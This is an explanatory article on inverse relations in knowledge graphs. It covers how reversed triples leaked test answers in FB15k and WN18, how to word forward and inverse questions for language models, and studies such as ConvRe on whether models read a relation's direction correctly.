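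Storing both directions of a relation is mainly a convenience. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inverse statements duplicate work, data, and may be out of sync*, contributors explain that Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles, can't run queries. To list Alec Baldwin's children, an infobox needs the children on his own item, even if their items already name him as their father. But editors then enter facts twice, and the two versions can come to disagree. One proposed solution is a "virtual" property that Wikidata would store only once but people could see and edit in both places.

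Storing both directions would be impractical for some relations. Every person in Wikidata is an "instance of" human, so the item for "human" would have to list them all.

Semantic Arts, a consultancy, used to name inverses as a rule but now does so only when it has a compelling reason. It warns that they clutter the list of relations, slow inference and can double the number of triples. TopQuadrant's *Modify > Declare inverse property*, documentation for a commercial graph editor, recommends declaring inverses and says they add no storage. The two sources disagree less about storage than they seem to, because a declaration takes almost no space and the number of triples doubles only if software derives and saves all the reverse triples.

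### How inverse pairs gave away test answers

Freebase, a large graph that Google later closed, stored each new fact as a pair of triples, one in each direction, such as (A Room with a View, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, film, A Room with a View) (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020, *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*). These pairs caused a serious problem when researchers made tests from the graph.

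The tests measured link prediction, in which a program learns from some of a graph's triples and then fills in the missing entity in others. It has to answer both (h, r, ?) and (?, r, t). Researchers mostly used two datasets from 2013: FB15k, with 592,213 triples from Freebase, and WN18, with 151,442 triples from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. In both, a random split put some triples in a training set and others in a test set.

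A random split works only if each fact appears once. If the first James Ivory triple is in the test set and the second is in the training set, a program can find the director by looking for a training triple that ends in the film. To do this, it only has to learn that the two relations are inverses, which it can do from the many other pairs of triples.

Toutanova and Chen drew attention to the problem in 2015. They found that the training set already linked the two entities, by any relation in either direction, in 80.9% of the test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18. Akrami and colleagues counted only true reversals, using Freebase's own list of inverse relations for FB15k, and found them for 41,529 of its 59,071 test triples (70.3%) and 4,658 of the 5,000 in WN18 (93.2%). The 93.2% is about what one would expect if every triple in WN18 had a reversed partner, since 93.4% of all its triples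 are in the training set.

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured how much this helped. They compared ConvE, their own neural network, with a program that relied only on which relations were inverses. The program looked for a reversed copy of each test triple and chose an answer at random if there was none. The table gives the share of test questions for which each ranked the right entity first, on the original datasets and on two corrected versions.

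| Dataset | Relations | Inverse rule | ConvE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18 | 18 | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| FB15k | 1,345 | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| WN18RR (corrected) | 11 | 35% | 40% |
| FB15k-237 (corrected) | 237 | 0.7% | 23.7% |

A lookup rule beat the neural network on the original datasets, so a high score on them was little evidence that a program had learned anything about films or words beyond which relations are inverses of each other.

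Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 from FB15k's 401 most frequent relations. They kept only one of any two relations that shared at least 97% of their entity pairs, in the same or reverse order, which left 237 relations. They then removed every test triple whose two entities had any direct link in the training set. They acknowledged that such links could exist in realistic use, but wanted to exclude the remaining trivial cases.

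The second step matters because comparing relations can miss partial inverses. Akrami and colleagues treat two relations as reversed duplicates if

|T₁ ∩ T₂⁻¹| / |T₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂⁻¹| / |T₂| > 0.8,

where T₁ and T₂ are their sets of pairs. In a graph with both parents of every person, all the "father" pairs would reappear reversed under "child", but only half the "child" pairs would reappear under "father". The second ratio would be 0.5, so the rule would keep both relations. Yet a "child" triple in the training set could still give away the answer to a question about someone's father.

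Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR by removing inverse relations from WN18. Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations formed seven inverse pairs, so keeping one from each pair left 11 relations. But three of those 11 are symmetric, and a symmetric relation has no separate inverse to delete. The training set can still contain (begin, verb group, start) when the test set contains (start, verb group, begin), so the inverse rule still scores 35%.

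The leak also distorted comparisons between methods. Akrami and colleagues compared two embedding models, which are link-prediction programs that represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers. On FB15k, the later model, ComplEx, had the right entity among its first ten guesses 83.2% of the time, against 62.4% for TransE, a simple early model. On FB15k-237, TransE did better, with 47.5% against 42.3% for ComplEx.

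Even a model that can't represent direction could do well. DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the corresponding numbers for its three parts and adding the results:

score(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ.

DistMult scores a triple with a sum that stays the same when the head h and tail t are swapped, so it gives (France, capital, Paris) and (Paris, capital, France) the same score. In the comparison by Dettmers and colleagues, it still ranked the right entity in its top ten for 82.4% of the questions in FB15k. If DistMult learns the same numbers for two inverse relations, training on a triple also raises the score of its reversed copy in the test set.

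Akrami and colleagues argue that FB15k and WN18 are "completely misleading" and that researchers should stop using them. The sources of these datasets added both triples of a pair together, so nobody would need to predict one from the other. The argument is convincing for these datasets but doesn't apply to every graph. Wikidata records some marriages for only one spouse, and predicting the missing reverse statement would be useful there. Akrami and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions can be useful when the two triples aren't available together.

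Some researchers still use the old datasets. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports results on the two originals and their corrected versions. Newer software can remove the leak from other graphs. *KGATE* (2026) describes a program that detects near-inverse relations and deletes the reversed copy of each test triple from the training set.

Training a language model on some questions from a graph and testing it on others carries the same risk. In *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, Tran and Takasu (2025) avoid it by splitting the triples before they make questions from them. Their graph describes computer science papers and stores each of its five relations in one direction only. They write a forward and an inverse question for every triple, such as "What papers did this author write?" and "Who wrote this paper?" Both questions about a triple are therefore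 in the same split, and the 3,724 test triples yield 7,448 test questions.

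## How the wording changes when the question asks for the other entity

Tran and Takasu wrote ten question templates for their five relations, because a template for one direction doesn't work in the other. Graph designers label a relation so that it makes sense from head to tail. If a tester replaces France with Paris in "What is the capital of France?", the question becomes "What is the capital of Paris?", which has no answer. The inverse question needs different words or a different word order.

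### Six triples in both directions

The table turns six triples into statements. Each statement names one entity and ends with a blank for the other.

| Triple | Asking for the tail | Asking for the head | What the inverse needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Pierre Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie) | A child of Pierre Curie is ___ | A parent of Irène Joliot-Curie is ___ | a converse noun |
| (Franz Kafka, wrote, *The Trial*) | Franz Kafka wrote ___ | *The Trial* was written by ___ | the passive |
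| (beef, has nutrient, iron) | Beef has the nutrient ___ | Iron is a nutrient in ___ | a preposition |
| (Europe, has part, Estonia) | Europe includes ___ | Estonia belongs to ___ | a different verb |
| (France, capital, Paris) | The capital of France is ___ | Paris is the capital of ___ | a new word order |
| (Napoleon, native language, Corsican) | Napoleon's native language was ___ | Among those who grew up speaking Corsican was ___ | a full paraphrase |

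Nearly every verb that takes an object has a passive, so labels such as "wrote" and "cites" are easy to reverse. Fewer nouns have a matching noun for the reverse relation. English has pairs for family and work, such as "parent" and "child" or "employer" and "employee", but no noun for a thing that has a particular capital.

When the label is a noun, changing the word order is the most general method. "The X of h is t" becomes "t is the X of h", whatever X means, so a program can do this for thousands of relations. A question can keep the label by using the possessive. For example, HalluHunter, the program in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, asks "Which country's capital is Washington D.C.?"

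But a new word order can also change which kinds of answer fit the sentence. "Corsican was the native language of ___" is correct English, but "most people in Corsica" completes it as well as "Napoleon" does. The paraphrase in the table makes it clearer that the answer is a person, but a simple rule couldn't produce it from the label.

### Question words and type hints

In a question, a word such as "who" stands for the hidden entity and can be the subject, so "Who wrote *The Trial*?" needs no passive, although the matching statement does. The question word usually changes with the direction, for example from "Where was Dante born?" to "Who was born in Florence?" "Where" includes the meaning of "in", so "in" has to return when the question names the place. Rules can get this wrong, as in HalluHunter's "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated at?", which has an unnecessary "at".

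The question word also gives the model a hint. "What has Paris as its capital?" has at least two right answers, because Paris is also the capital of the region Île-de-France. "Which country has Paris as its capital?" rules out the region. It also makes guessing easier, because "which country" leaves about 200 candidates, nearly all of which have a capital, while "which city" leaves many thousands, few of which are capitals.

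The strength of the hint depends on the type. Tran and Takasu's graph contains 20 conferences and 8,680 authors, so a random guess within the right type would be correct one time in 20 for a paper's conference but only one time in 8,680 for a paper's sole author. In their dataset, "Where was this paper published?" is a forward question and "Who wrote this paper?" is an inverse one. A comparison of scores on these two questions would therefore partly reflect the type of answer, not just the direction of the question.

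A person's name can also make the answer easier to guess. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined whether small models could use facts learned from English text when tested in Persian. For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four wrong ones of the same type. When the researchers drew the wrong answers at random, a model could often pick the right birthplace by matching a Persian name with an Iranian city, so they made a harder version in which the wrong birthplaces for an Iranian were other major Iranian cities. The same cue would help much less with an open question in the opposite direction, such as "Who was born in Shiraz?", because every Iranian would remain a candidate.

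If the forward and inverse questions offer the same number of options, all of the right type, random guessing is equally accurate on both, but offering options makes the test measure recognition instead of recall.

### Where the blank can go

BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank, so one sentence can serve both directions, as in "The capital of France is ___" and "The capital of ___ is Paris". Most current language models work from left to right. When such a model continues "The capital of", "Paris" isn't in its input yet, so any country fits. To ask for France, the tester needs a sentence that names Paris first and ends where the answer should come, such as "Paris is the capital of". This is a separate template from "The capital of France is", and the tester has to check both.

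Neither template forces the model to name an entity. "Paris is the capital of" can continue with "fashion", and "Franz Kafka wrote" can continue with "in German". If this happens more often in one direction, the model will score lower there even if it knows the facts equally well. A wh-question largely avoids the problem, because the model reads the whole question before it answers and the hidden entity can have any role in the sentence.

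Another solution is to compare the probabilities of complete sentences, as Wiland and colleagues do in BEAR. This suits Persian, which usually puts the verb at the end, after the object. Oji and colleagues wrote five templates for each relation and calculated

score(o) = (1/5) × Σₖ log p(Tₖ(s, o)) / |Tₖ(s, o)|,

where Tₖ(s, o) is template k with the subject s and a candidate answer o filled in, and |Tₖ(s, o)| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length keeps long names from losing merely because they are long.

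The researchers also scored each of the five templates separately. All five asked for the same entity, but accuracy still varied by up to 5.2 percentage points for the same model. In a similar test, the choice of template alone could therefore produce a gap of that size between forward and inverse questions.

Complete sentences can also hide the effect of direction. Suppose that a tester wants to know whether a model can get from Paris to France, and compares "The capital of X is Paris" for different countries X. If each name is one token, then, apart from a term that is the same for every country, the log-probability of the sentence is

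log p(X | The capital of) + log p(is | The capital of X) + log p(Paris | The capital of X is).

The last term is the probability the model would use to answer the forward question. A model that knows France's capital but can't complete "Paris is the capital of" could still choose France. To test the inverse direction, the tester should compare sentences that name Paris before the candidate, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain".

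### Datasets with both wordings

KG20C-QA, the question set that Tran and Takasu made from their graph of computer science papers, has one template for each direction of each relation. The table describes what each template asks.

| Relation | The forward question asks | The inverse question asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| author in affiliation | where a given author works | who works at a given organisation |
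| author write paper | which papers a given author wrote | who wrote a given paper |
| paper in domain | which domains a given paper belongs to | which papers belong to a given domain |
| paper cite paper | which papers a given paper cites | which papers cite a given paper |
| paper in venue | where a given paper was published | which papers were published at a given conference |

The templates contain "this author" or "this paper", and names replace these words in the finished questions. The ten templates turn 55,607 triples into 111,214 questions, of which 96,426 are for training. Tran and Takasu didn't need to name an inverse relation, because both questions in each pair use the same verb. The two citation questions, "Which papers does this paper cite?" and "Which papers cite this paper?", are the easiest to confuse. Both ask for papers, so the question word doesn't indicate the direction,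 and the only difference apart from word order is "does".

For authorship, the inverse question is the more natural one. Tran and Takasu give "Who wrote this paper?" as an example of what a researcher might want to know. This question is inverse only because their graph makes the author the head. Wikidata makes the written work the head, so the same question would be forward there. We therefore can't assume that inverse questions are always awkward, or that a model finds a question hard because it runs against the direction of the graph. Tran and Takasu's experiments can't separate the effects of wording and direction, because the researchers tested only link-prediction programs, which work on the triples, and left the English questions for future work.

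In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the templates for BAKE, a test of models in which researchers have deliberately changed a fact. For each of 25 Wikidata relations r, GPT-4o wrote one set of templates, T(r), for the relation and another, T(r⁻¹), for its inverse. The table gives one template from each set, with an example name in the gap.

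| Relation | From T(r) | From T(r⁻¹) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| capital | The capital of France is | Paris is the capital of |
| chief executive | The chief executive officer of Microsoft is | Satya Nadella is the chief executive officer of |
| founded | Henry Dunant, who has founded | The Red Cross has been founded by |
| currency | Japan, which has the currency | The yen is the currency utilized in |

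The templates for capitals and chief executives change only the word order. The inverse template for "founded" uses the passive and begins with "The", which suits the Red Cross but not Apple ("The Apple has been founded by").

BAKE isn't consistent about which direction is forward. One example starts from (Paris, capital of, France), so "What is the capital of England?" tests the reverse direction. Another stores the relation from the West Midlands to its capital, so "The capital of West Midlands metropolitan county is" is a forward prompt. The Paris example also changes the format, from an unfinished statement in the forward prompt to a question in the reverse one. Xu and colleagues found gaps of more than 90 percentage points between the directions with many editing methods. These details are unlikely to explain gaps that large, but they could matter in a test with smaller ones.

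Their yes/no questions, such as "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", are ungrammatical, and they test recognition instead of recall.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KERMIT*, had GPT-4 Turbo name the inverse relation instead of writing a sentence. Their program predicts missing triples from text. An earlier program of this kind put "reverse" in front of every label, which produced clumsy ones such as "reverse similar to", although "similar to" is already its own inverse. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the label and a few example triples (h, r, t), and asked for a relation r′ that made (t, r′, h) true for every example.

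Some of the results are good, such as "is part of" for "has part" and "nutrient in food" for "food has nutrient". But "person's gender" became "gender of person". This works between two entities, since male is the gender of the musician Rick Wakeman. On its own, though, the new label means the same as the old one, so a tester who wrote a question from it would probably ask for the gender again.

### Typical errors and how to find them

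*ErrEval* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in machine-written questions. These faults include missing the intended answer, vague wording and grammatical errors such as the wrong tense. All of them occur in questions made from triples, and some affect one direction more than the other.

The most serious error is to ask for the wrong entity. One of Li and colleagues' triples is (land reform, hypernym, reform), where a hypernym is a broader term. There, they give the inverse of "hypernym" as "is a type of", which would make reform a type of land reform. A model asked to suggest possible heads still produced sensible kinds of reform, such as "legal reform" and "economic reform", probably because the example triples in its prompt showed the intended direction. A closed-book question normally has no such examples, and "What is reform a type of?" would get a different answer, such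 as "change".

A question can also reveal its answer. Oji and colleagues give the triple (flag of Sweden, applies to jurisdiction, Sweden) as an example from older test sets. "Which jurisdiction does the flag of Sweden apply to?" contains the whole answer. If the question instead names only Sweden and asks for the flag, searching it for the exact answer, "flag of Sweden", would miss the problem. A better check also tests whether the answer contains the named entity.

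Some inverses are correct but unnatural. To test whether a model has learned the invented fact that Hazel Hawke's spouse is Norodom Sihanouk, BAKE uses the forward prompt "The spouse of Hazel Hawke is" and the reverse prompt "Norodom Sihanouk, who is the spouse of". Since "spouse" is symmetric, "The spouse of Norodom Sihanouk is" would have tested the same thing without changing the grammar.

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, used an early automatic check for unnatural wording. They filled in several templates for each triple and varied the grammar by rule. They then used GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, to calculate each sentence's perplexity,

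PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text likely. They kept the best version of each template and then the best of those. This removes clumsy sentences, but it doesn't check their meaning. "What is the capital of Paris?" is perfectly good English.

A missing date can make a correct answer look wrong. KG20C-QA asks "Where does this author work?" in the present tense, but its graph covers papers published between 1990 and 2010. A model that names the author's current employer may therefore be marked wrong. The effect can also depend on which entity the question asks for. If the triple is (Apple, chief executive officer, Steve Jobs), BAKE's template gives "The chief executive officer of Apple is", and an up-to-date model won't name Jobs. The inverse prompt, "Steve Jobs is the chief executive officer of", is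 just as outdated, but the model will probably still answer "Apple". The inverse question would then look easier only because the date was missing.

In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) make questions to train models that search Wikidata. Many of these questions describe the answer through a chain of facts. For the longer questions, they first run a SPARQL query to confirm that the facts fit only one entity in their copy of the graph. After a language model writes a question, a program rejects it if it contains the answer or the name of another entity that should stay hidden. A second model checks that the longer questions include every condition, ask for the right thing and read naturally.

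Of 2,003 sets of facts that passed the graph check, 1,498 led to an accepted question. The researchers accepted 227 of these despite wording problems, as long as the meaning and the answer were right. They didn't have people measure how often a question had lost part of its meaning, so we don't know how many errors the second model missed.

The query in this method checks the facts before anyone has written a question. To check the wording too, someone who hasn't seen the original triple can turn the finished question back into a query, run it on the graph and compare the result with the answer key. "What is the capital of Paris?" becomes (Paris, capital, ?), which should return nothing. "What has Paris as its capital?" may return both France and Île-de-France, in which case the question needs a type hint or a longer answer key.

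A language model can save work by writing the query, but it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the question. Efeoglu and Paschke found that small open models often confuse a relation with its inverse. A stronger model can also fail, by guessing what a faulty question was supposed to mean and writing the query for that instead.

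## Whether models read the direction of a relation correctly

To answer "Who is a parent of Irène Joliot-Curie?", a model has to understand the direction of "parent of" and then recall a name. If it misreads the question as asking for a child, it may reply "Hélène Langevin-Joliot", who is Irène's daughter. The answer key lists only Marie and Pierre Curie, so the model appears not to know who Irène's parents are.

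The model that writes the questions can make the same mistake. Suppose a tester hides the head of (Niels Bohr, child, Aage Bohr) and the model writes "Who is a child of Aage Bohr?" A tested model that replies "Tomas Bohr" has answered the question correctly, but the answer key lists "Niels Bohr".

Researchers can test reading separately from recall by stating the fact in the prompt. Models that show the reversal curse (the failure to produce a fact in the direction opposite to their training) can still reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, according to The Decoder's news report *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*. Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, ask whether models fail to reverse facts because they haven't learned the logic of words like "father" and "son" or because the left-to-right order of their training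 gets in the way.

### Which relations a model can misread

Many relations are hard to misread. A model can't mistake "Which country has Paris as its capital?" for a question about the capital of Paris, because cities don't have capitals. The risk is greatest when the head and the tail have the same type, as with parents and children, parts and wholes, or papers that cite other papers, because both readings then have sensible answers.

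For these relations, the graph can help find the error. If the question asks for the head of (?, child, Irène Joliot-Curie) and the model replies x, the tester can look for (Irène Joliot-Curie, child, x). If that triple exists, x is a correct answer to the opposite question. Someone still has to read the question to tell which of the two models reversed the relation.

Models also reverse relations when they turn text into triples, which is the opposite of writing a question from a triple. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examines 50 errors by hand and lists reversed direction, such as "contains" in place of "part of", among the typical ones. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) reports that swapped subjects and objects were a common error, and that triples became more accurate when the model also described each relation in words. The model then checked each triple against its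 description. If a triple didn't match, the researchers discarded every triple with that relation in the document. A tester could apply the same check to questions, though it would also discard some good ones.

### Redefined labels in ConvRe

Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, tested whether models could read a relation against its usual direction. Their test, ConvRe, has 1,240 triples and 17 relations. They left out symmetric relations, and relations like "native language", where the entity types would reveal the answer.

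Each prompt defines a relation and then gives the model two options to choose from. Under the usual definition of "has part", (x, has part, y) means "x has a part called y". Under the converse definition, the same triple means "y has a part called x". The correct answer to (?, has part, hilt) is then a part of a hilt, although a reader going by the label would expect a sword.

The model matches a triple to a sentence in one task and a sentence to a triple in the other. Qi and colleagues also reworded the sentences so that models couldn't rely on words shared with the definition. In a further experiment on 328 sampled triples, they replaced every label with "relation R". The table gives GPT-4's accuracy without worked examples, on tasks where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

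| Definition | Sentences | Triple to sentence | Sentence to triple | Triple to sentence, "relation R" | Sentence to triple, "relation R" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | original | 98.7% | 93.6% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Usual | reworded | 93.5% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| Converse | original | 22.7% | 17.1% | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| Converse | reworded | 16.4% | 14.4% | 43.9% | 49.4% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that models often rely on shortcuts instead of understanding the relation. But a model that couldn't tell the directions apart would score about 50%, and GPT-4 scored far below that. To be wrong so consistently, it must have distinguished the two directions and kept to the normal meaning of "has part" despite the instruction. A model that always used the label's normal meaning would score 100% on the usual definitions and 0% on the converse ones. Flan-T5 XXL, an open model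 from Google, came close, scoring 97.8% and 4.8% when matching original sentences to triples.

So the low scores on familiar labels mostly measure whether a model will follow an odd instruction. An ordinary inverse question has no such instruction, so the first two rows are better evidence of how GPT-4 would read that kind of question.

The results for "relation R" are harder to explain this way, because that label has no usual meaning that could interfere. GPT-4 still did no better than guessing when the definition put y before x. It seems to have had trouble keeping track of the order, at least when it answered immediately. Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and a reminder to watch the order raised its score on converse definitions to 93.0% in the task of matching triples to reworded sentences. With the same help, it scored 52.7% in the other task, even with the original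 sentences.

Weaker models had trouble even with the usual definitions. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 83.5% of triples to the right sentence when the sentences kept their original wording, but only 49.0% after rewording. Inverse questions often need different words from the relation's label, so a weak model may get one wrong because of the rewording even if it can follow the relation itself.

Accuracy also depended on the label. In the hardest version of the triple-to-sentence task, GPT-4 scored 71.3% on "hypernym" (a broader term) and 16.4% across all relations. One likely reason is that "hypernym", unlike "has part", doesn't specify the direction of the relation. The triple (x, hypernym, y) could mean that x is the hypernym of y or the reverse, so neither definition contradicts the label.

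One of the worked examples has a similar problem. It presents "y is the successor of x" as the converse meaning of (x, successor, y), but that is how graphs normally use such nouns. For example, (France, capital, Paris) means that Paris is the capital of France. For some labels, then, the meaning presented as the converse may be the ordinary one.

Nobody appears to have published ConvRe scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The project's code repository, 3B-Group's *ConvRe* (2023), lists only models from 2023 or earlier. The results are therefore best treated as a record of how older models performed, especially since current models can usually reason before they answer.

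### Reading the relation from a sentence

In August 2026, Efeoglu and Paschke tested whether models read the direction of a relation correctly, without redefining anything. They gave five small open models a sentence that states a fact and asked for the relation between its two entities, once in each direction. The options were a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. The answer to both questions is a relation, not an entity, so neither is a forward or inverse question in the usual sense.

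They used 5,457 sentences with 27 relation labels. Some came from *FewRel*, for which Han, Zhu and colleagues had crowdworkers check 70,000 Wikipedia sentences covering 100 relations. The others came from TekGen, which pairs sentences with Wikidata triples.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The first figure in each cell is for prompts that give only the labels, and the figure in brackets is for prompts that also give Wikidata's descriptions of them.

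| Model | FewRel, head to tail | FewRel, tail to head | TekGen, head to tail | TekGen, tail to head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% (47.3%) | 67.3% (50.5%) | 21.1% (29.1%) | 36.8% (26.7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3% (14.4%) | 2.0% (11.8%) | 7.5% (25.6%) | 5.9% (14.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% (24.9%) | 2.7% (69.6%) | 12.4% (22.5%) | 12.2% (28.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% (32.0%) | 52.9% (67.5%) | 28.7% (18.8%) | 27.6% (37.0%) |
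| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% (40.2%) | 47.7% (48.5%) | 38.8% (43.9%) | 25.0% (21.1%) |

On FewRel, the models did better from tail to head than from head to tail, averaging 54.1% and 35.0% across models, relation pairs and both kinds of prompt. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance, although the test treats 70 comparisons as independent when they all come from the same five models. On TekGen there was no clear difference, with averages of 54.6% and 56.4%. The effect therefore seems to depend on the sentences and relations in each dataset.

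Efeoglu and Paschke also checked whether the models were using what they knew about the people, by replacing the names with invented ones and then with the masks "XXX" and "YYY". Llama's score fell only from 67.3% to 63.7% with masked names, so it can't have depended much on recognising anyone.

Qwen2.5's results are harder to explain, because its score fell from 69.6% to 53.4% with masked names but to 14.4% with invented ones. If the only problem were that the model could no longer use what it knew about the people, masking should have lowered the score at least as much. An invented name can suggest the wrong sex for a father or mother, and the researchers didn't check whether the new sentences still made sense. Their software also missed some names. In the published example, it changed "Niels Bohr" to "Devin Rodriguez" but didn't change his son's name, Aage.

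### A doubtful answer key

The same example raises a larger problem. The answer key gives the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr as "child", but Wikidata's description of that label suggests the answer should be "father".

The key follows everyday English, whereas graphs normally use nouns the other way round, as with "capital". For a noun label L and the order from x to y, the two conventions are:

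everyday reading: x is the L of y

graph reading: y is the L of x.

When the prompt includes Wikidata's descriptions, a model that follows them gets the question wrong.

It is unclear how many questions have this problem, because Efeoglu and Paschke planned to release their data only after a venue had accepted the paper. They verified the directions against Wikidata and dropped inconsistent pairs. However, the query they print searches for relations in both directions and always returns the two entities in the same order. For Aage and Niels Bohr, it would list both "father" and "child" without showing which relation runs from Aage to Niels and which from Niels to Aage. A later step must have assigned the directions, and it could have swapped the labels.

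If the answer key were reversed only for the label "child", which applies to 988 of the 5,457 sentences, a model that read every label as Wikidata defines it could get at most 82% of the answers right. Labels such as "part of" and "based on" are less likely to be reversed, because their wording fixes the direction.

If the key were reversed throughout, a model that followed the graph convention perfectly would score 0% in both directions. Mistral and Qwen2.5 scored close to 0% in both directions on FewRel without descriptions. They may have consistently read the labels the opposite way from the key, or replied in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. The paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell which.

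There is some evidence against a swap throughout FewRel. If the descriptions contradicted the answer key everywhere, adding them should have lowered the scores of models that followed them, but it raised eight of the ten scores. Longer prompts can help for other reasons, however, such as making the choice of options clearer, so a swap is still possible. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that these models misunderstand inverse relations.

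Testers could avoid the dispute by checking whether a model changes its answer when they swap the names. A model that pays attention to direction should do so whichever convention it follows, while one that answers "father" both times has ignored the order. If there are only two possible answers, a model that always ignored the order would get exactly one question in each pair right, so its accuracies in the two directions would add up to 100%. Llama's 24.7% and 67.3% on FewRel look rather like this, but they are F1 scores, which don't have to add up in the same way. Counting how often Llama's answer changes for the same sentence would settle whether it ignores the order.

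A clearer question would also help. The answer to "Aage is the ___ of Niels Bohr" is clearly "child", and the answer to "The ___ of Aage is Niels Bohr" is clearly "father".

### What is known about stronger models

No published study appears to measure the ability to read a relation's direction on its own in the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest. It tested how well models identify relations between terms in papers on language technology. To study direction errors, the researchers used reversed pairs of terms for relations such as "part of". Open models that they trained for the task, including versions of Llama 2, generally made fewer of these errors than SciBERT, a smaller model for scientific text.

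They also tested GPT-5 mini but did not report a separate score for direction. Its overall macro-F1 was 23.8%, against 74.1% for the best of the trained models. This score is weak evidence of how well it reads direction, because about 90% of the pairs had no relation and GPT-5 mini often assigned one anyway.

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) also covers inverse relations, but in models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. It trains them on facts such as (Dana, parent, Bram) and holds out facts that follow from these, such as (Bram, child, Dana). A model could fail on a held-out fact because of how it learned the original fact or because of how it understands "parent".

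Testers who use a stronger model can check whether it reads the relation correctly by stating the facts in the prompt and wording the question as in the closed-book test. Given only "Ana is a parent of Ben" and asked "Who is a parent of Ben?", a model can choose Ana simply because hers is the only other name. The prompt should also state that Ben is a parent of Cora, so that Ana and Cora are both possible answers. If the model reliably chooses Ana in such cases but can't name Irène Joliot-Curie's parents, it probably isn't failing because it misreads "parent of".

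## How many right answers each direction has

A model that reads "parent of" correctly and knows the fact can still be marked wrong. Irène Joliot-Curie had two parents, but if the answer key lists only "Pierre Curie", the answer "Marie Curie" counts as wrong. Many inverse questions have far more than two right answers, so the gap between forward and inverse scores can depend more on how the tester handles those answers than on what the model knows.

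### Four kinds of relation

Researchers sort relations into four classes by how many partners an entity can have on each side. Xu and colleagues credit these classes to *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, and use them to choose the question formats in BAKE, their test of edited models.

| Class | Example | Right answers when asking for the tail | Right answers when asking for the head |
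| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one | (France, capital, Paris) | one | one |
| One-to-many | (Apple, developed, iPhone) | several | one |
| Many-to-one | (Dante, place of birth, Florence) | one | many |
| Many-to-many | (Germany, shares border with, Poland) | several | several |

The inverse of a many-to-one relation is one-to-many, and vice versa. The inverse of a one-to-one or many-to-many relation is in the same class as the original.

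Real data rarely fit the classes exactly. "Capital" is the standard example of a one-to-one relation, yet Paris is the capital of both France and Île-de-France. A more useful measure is how close a relation comes to having one answer in each direction.

### Functionality

Suchanek, Abiteboul and Senellart (2011), in *PARIS*, needed such a measure for a program that matches entities in different graphs. If one graph gives a person's birthplace as "London" and another gives "Londres", these must be the same city, because a person has only one birthplace. But a single mistaken entry can give someone two birthplaces, and the relation is then no longer strictly functional. They therefore replaced the strict definition with a number between 0 and 1:

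functionality = number of distinct heads / number of distinct head–tail pairs

inverse functionality = number of distinct tails / number of distinct head–tail pairs.

A functionality of 1 means every head has exactly one tail. Dividing 1 by the functionality gives the average number of tails per head, which is the average number of right answers to a forward question. Dividing 1 by the inverse functionality gives the average number of right answers to an inverse question.

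Suchanek and colleagues show why the number of heads should be divided by the number of triples rather than, more simply, by the number of tails. If n people all like the same n dishes, there are n² triples, so their formula gives n/n² = 1/n. Dividing heads by tails would give n/n = 1, although every person likes n dishes.

In *AMIE*, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues use the same measure in a program that finds rules in graphs, for example that the husband of a child's mother is usually the child's father. They looked through the relations by hand and found that most are more functional than inverse functional. An inverse question therefore tends to have more right answers than the forward question about the same triple. One likely reason is that graph designers tend to record a fact under the entity for which it has fewer values, such as a birthplace under the person rather than the city.

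Some relations are exceptions, such as "directed", which can link one director to many films. AMIE reverses these relations before it starts, so that every relation it works with is at least as functional as its inverse.

### A worked example: birthplaces

Suppose that a graph has the birthplaces of 1,000 people, who come from 50 cities, with 20 people from each. It then has 1,000 heads, 50 tails and 1,000 pairs:

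functionality = 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

inverse functionality = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05.

"Where was this person born?" has one right answer, but "Who was born in this city?" has 20 if the knowledge graph lists 20 people born there. If a tester makes one inverse question from each of those triples, the test asks about the city 20 times, with a different name in the answer key each time. A model that can name all 20 people and picks one at random each time will match the key one time in 20 on average, for a score of 5%. Always giving the same name also scores 5%, because that name is in the key for only one of the 20 questions.

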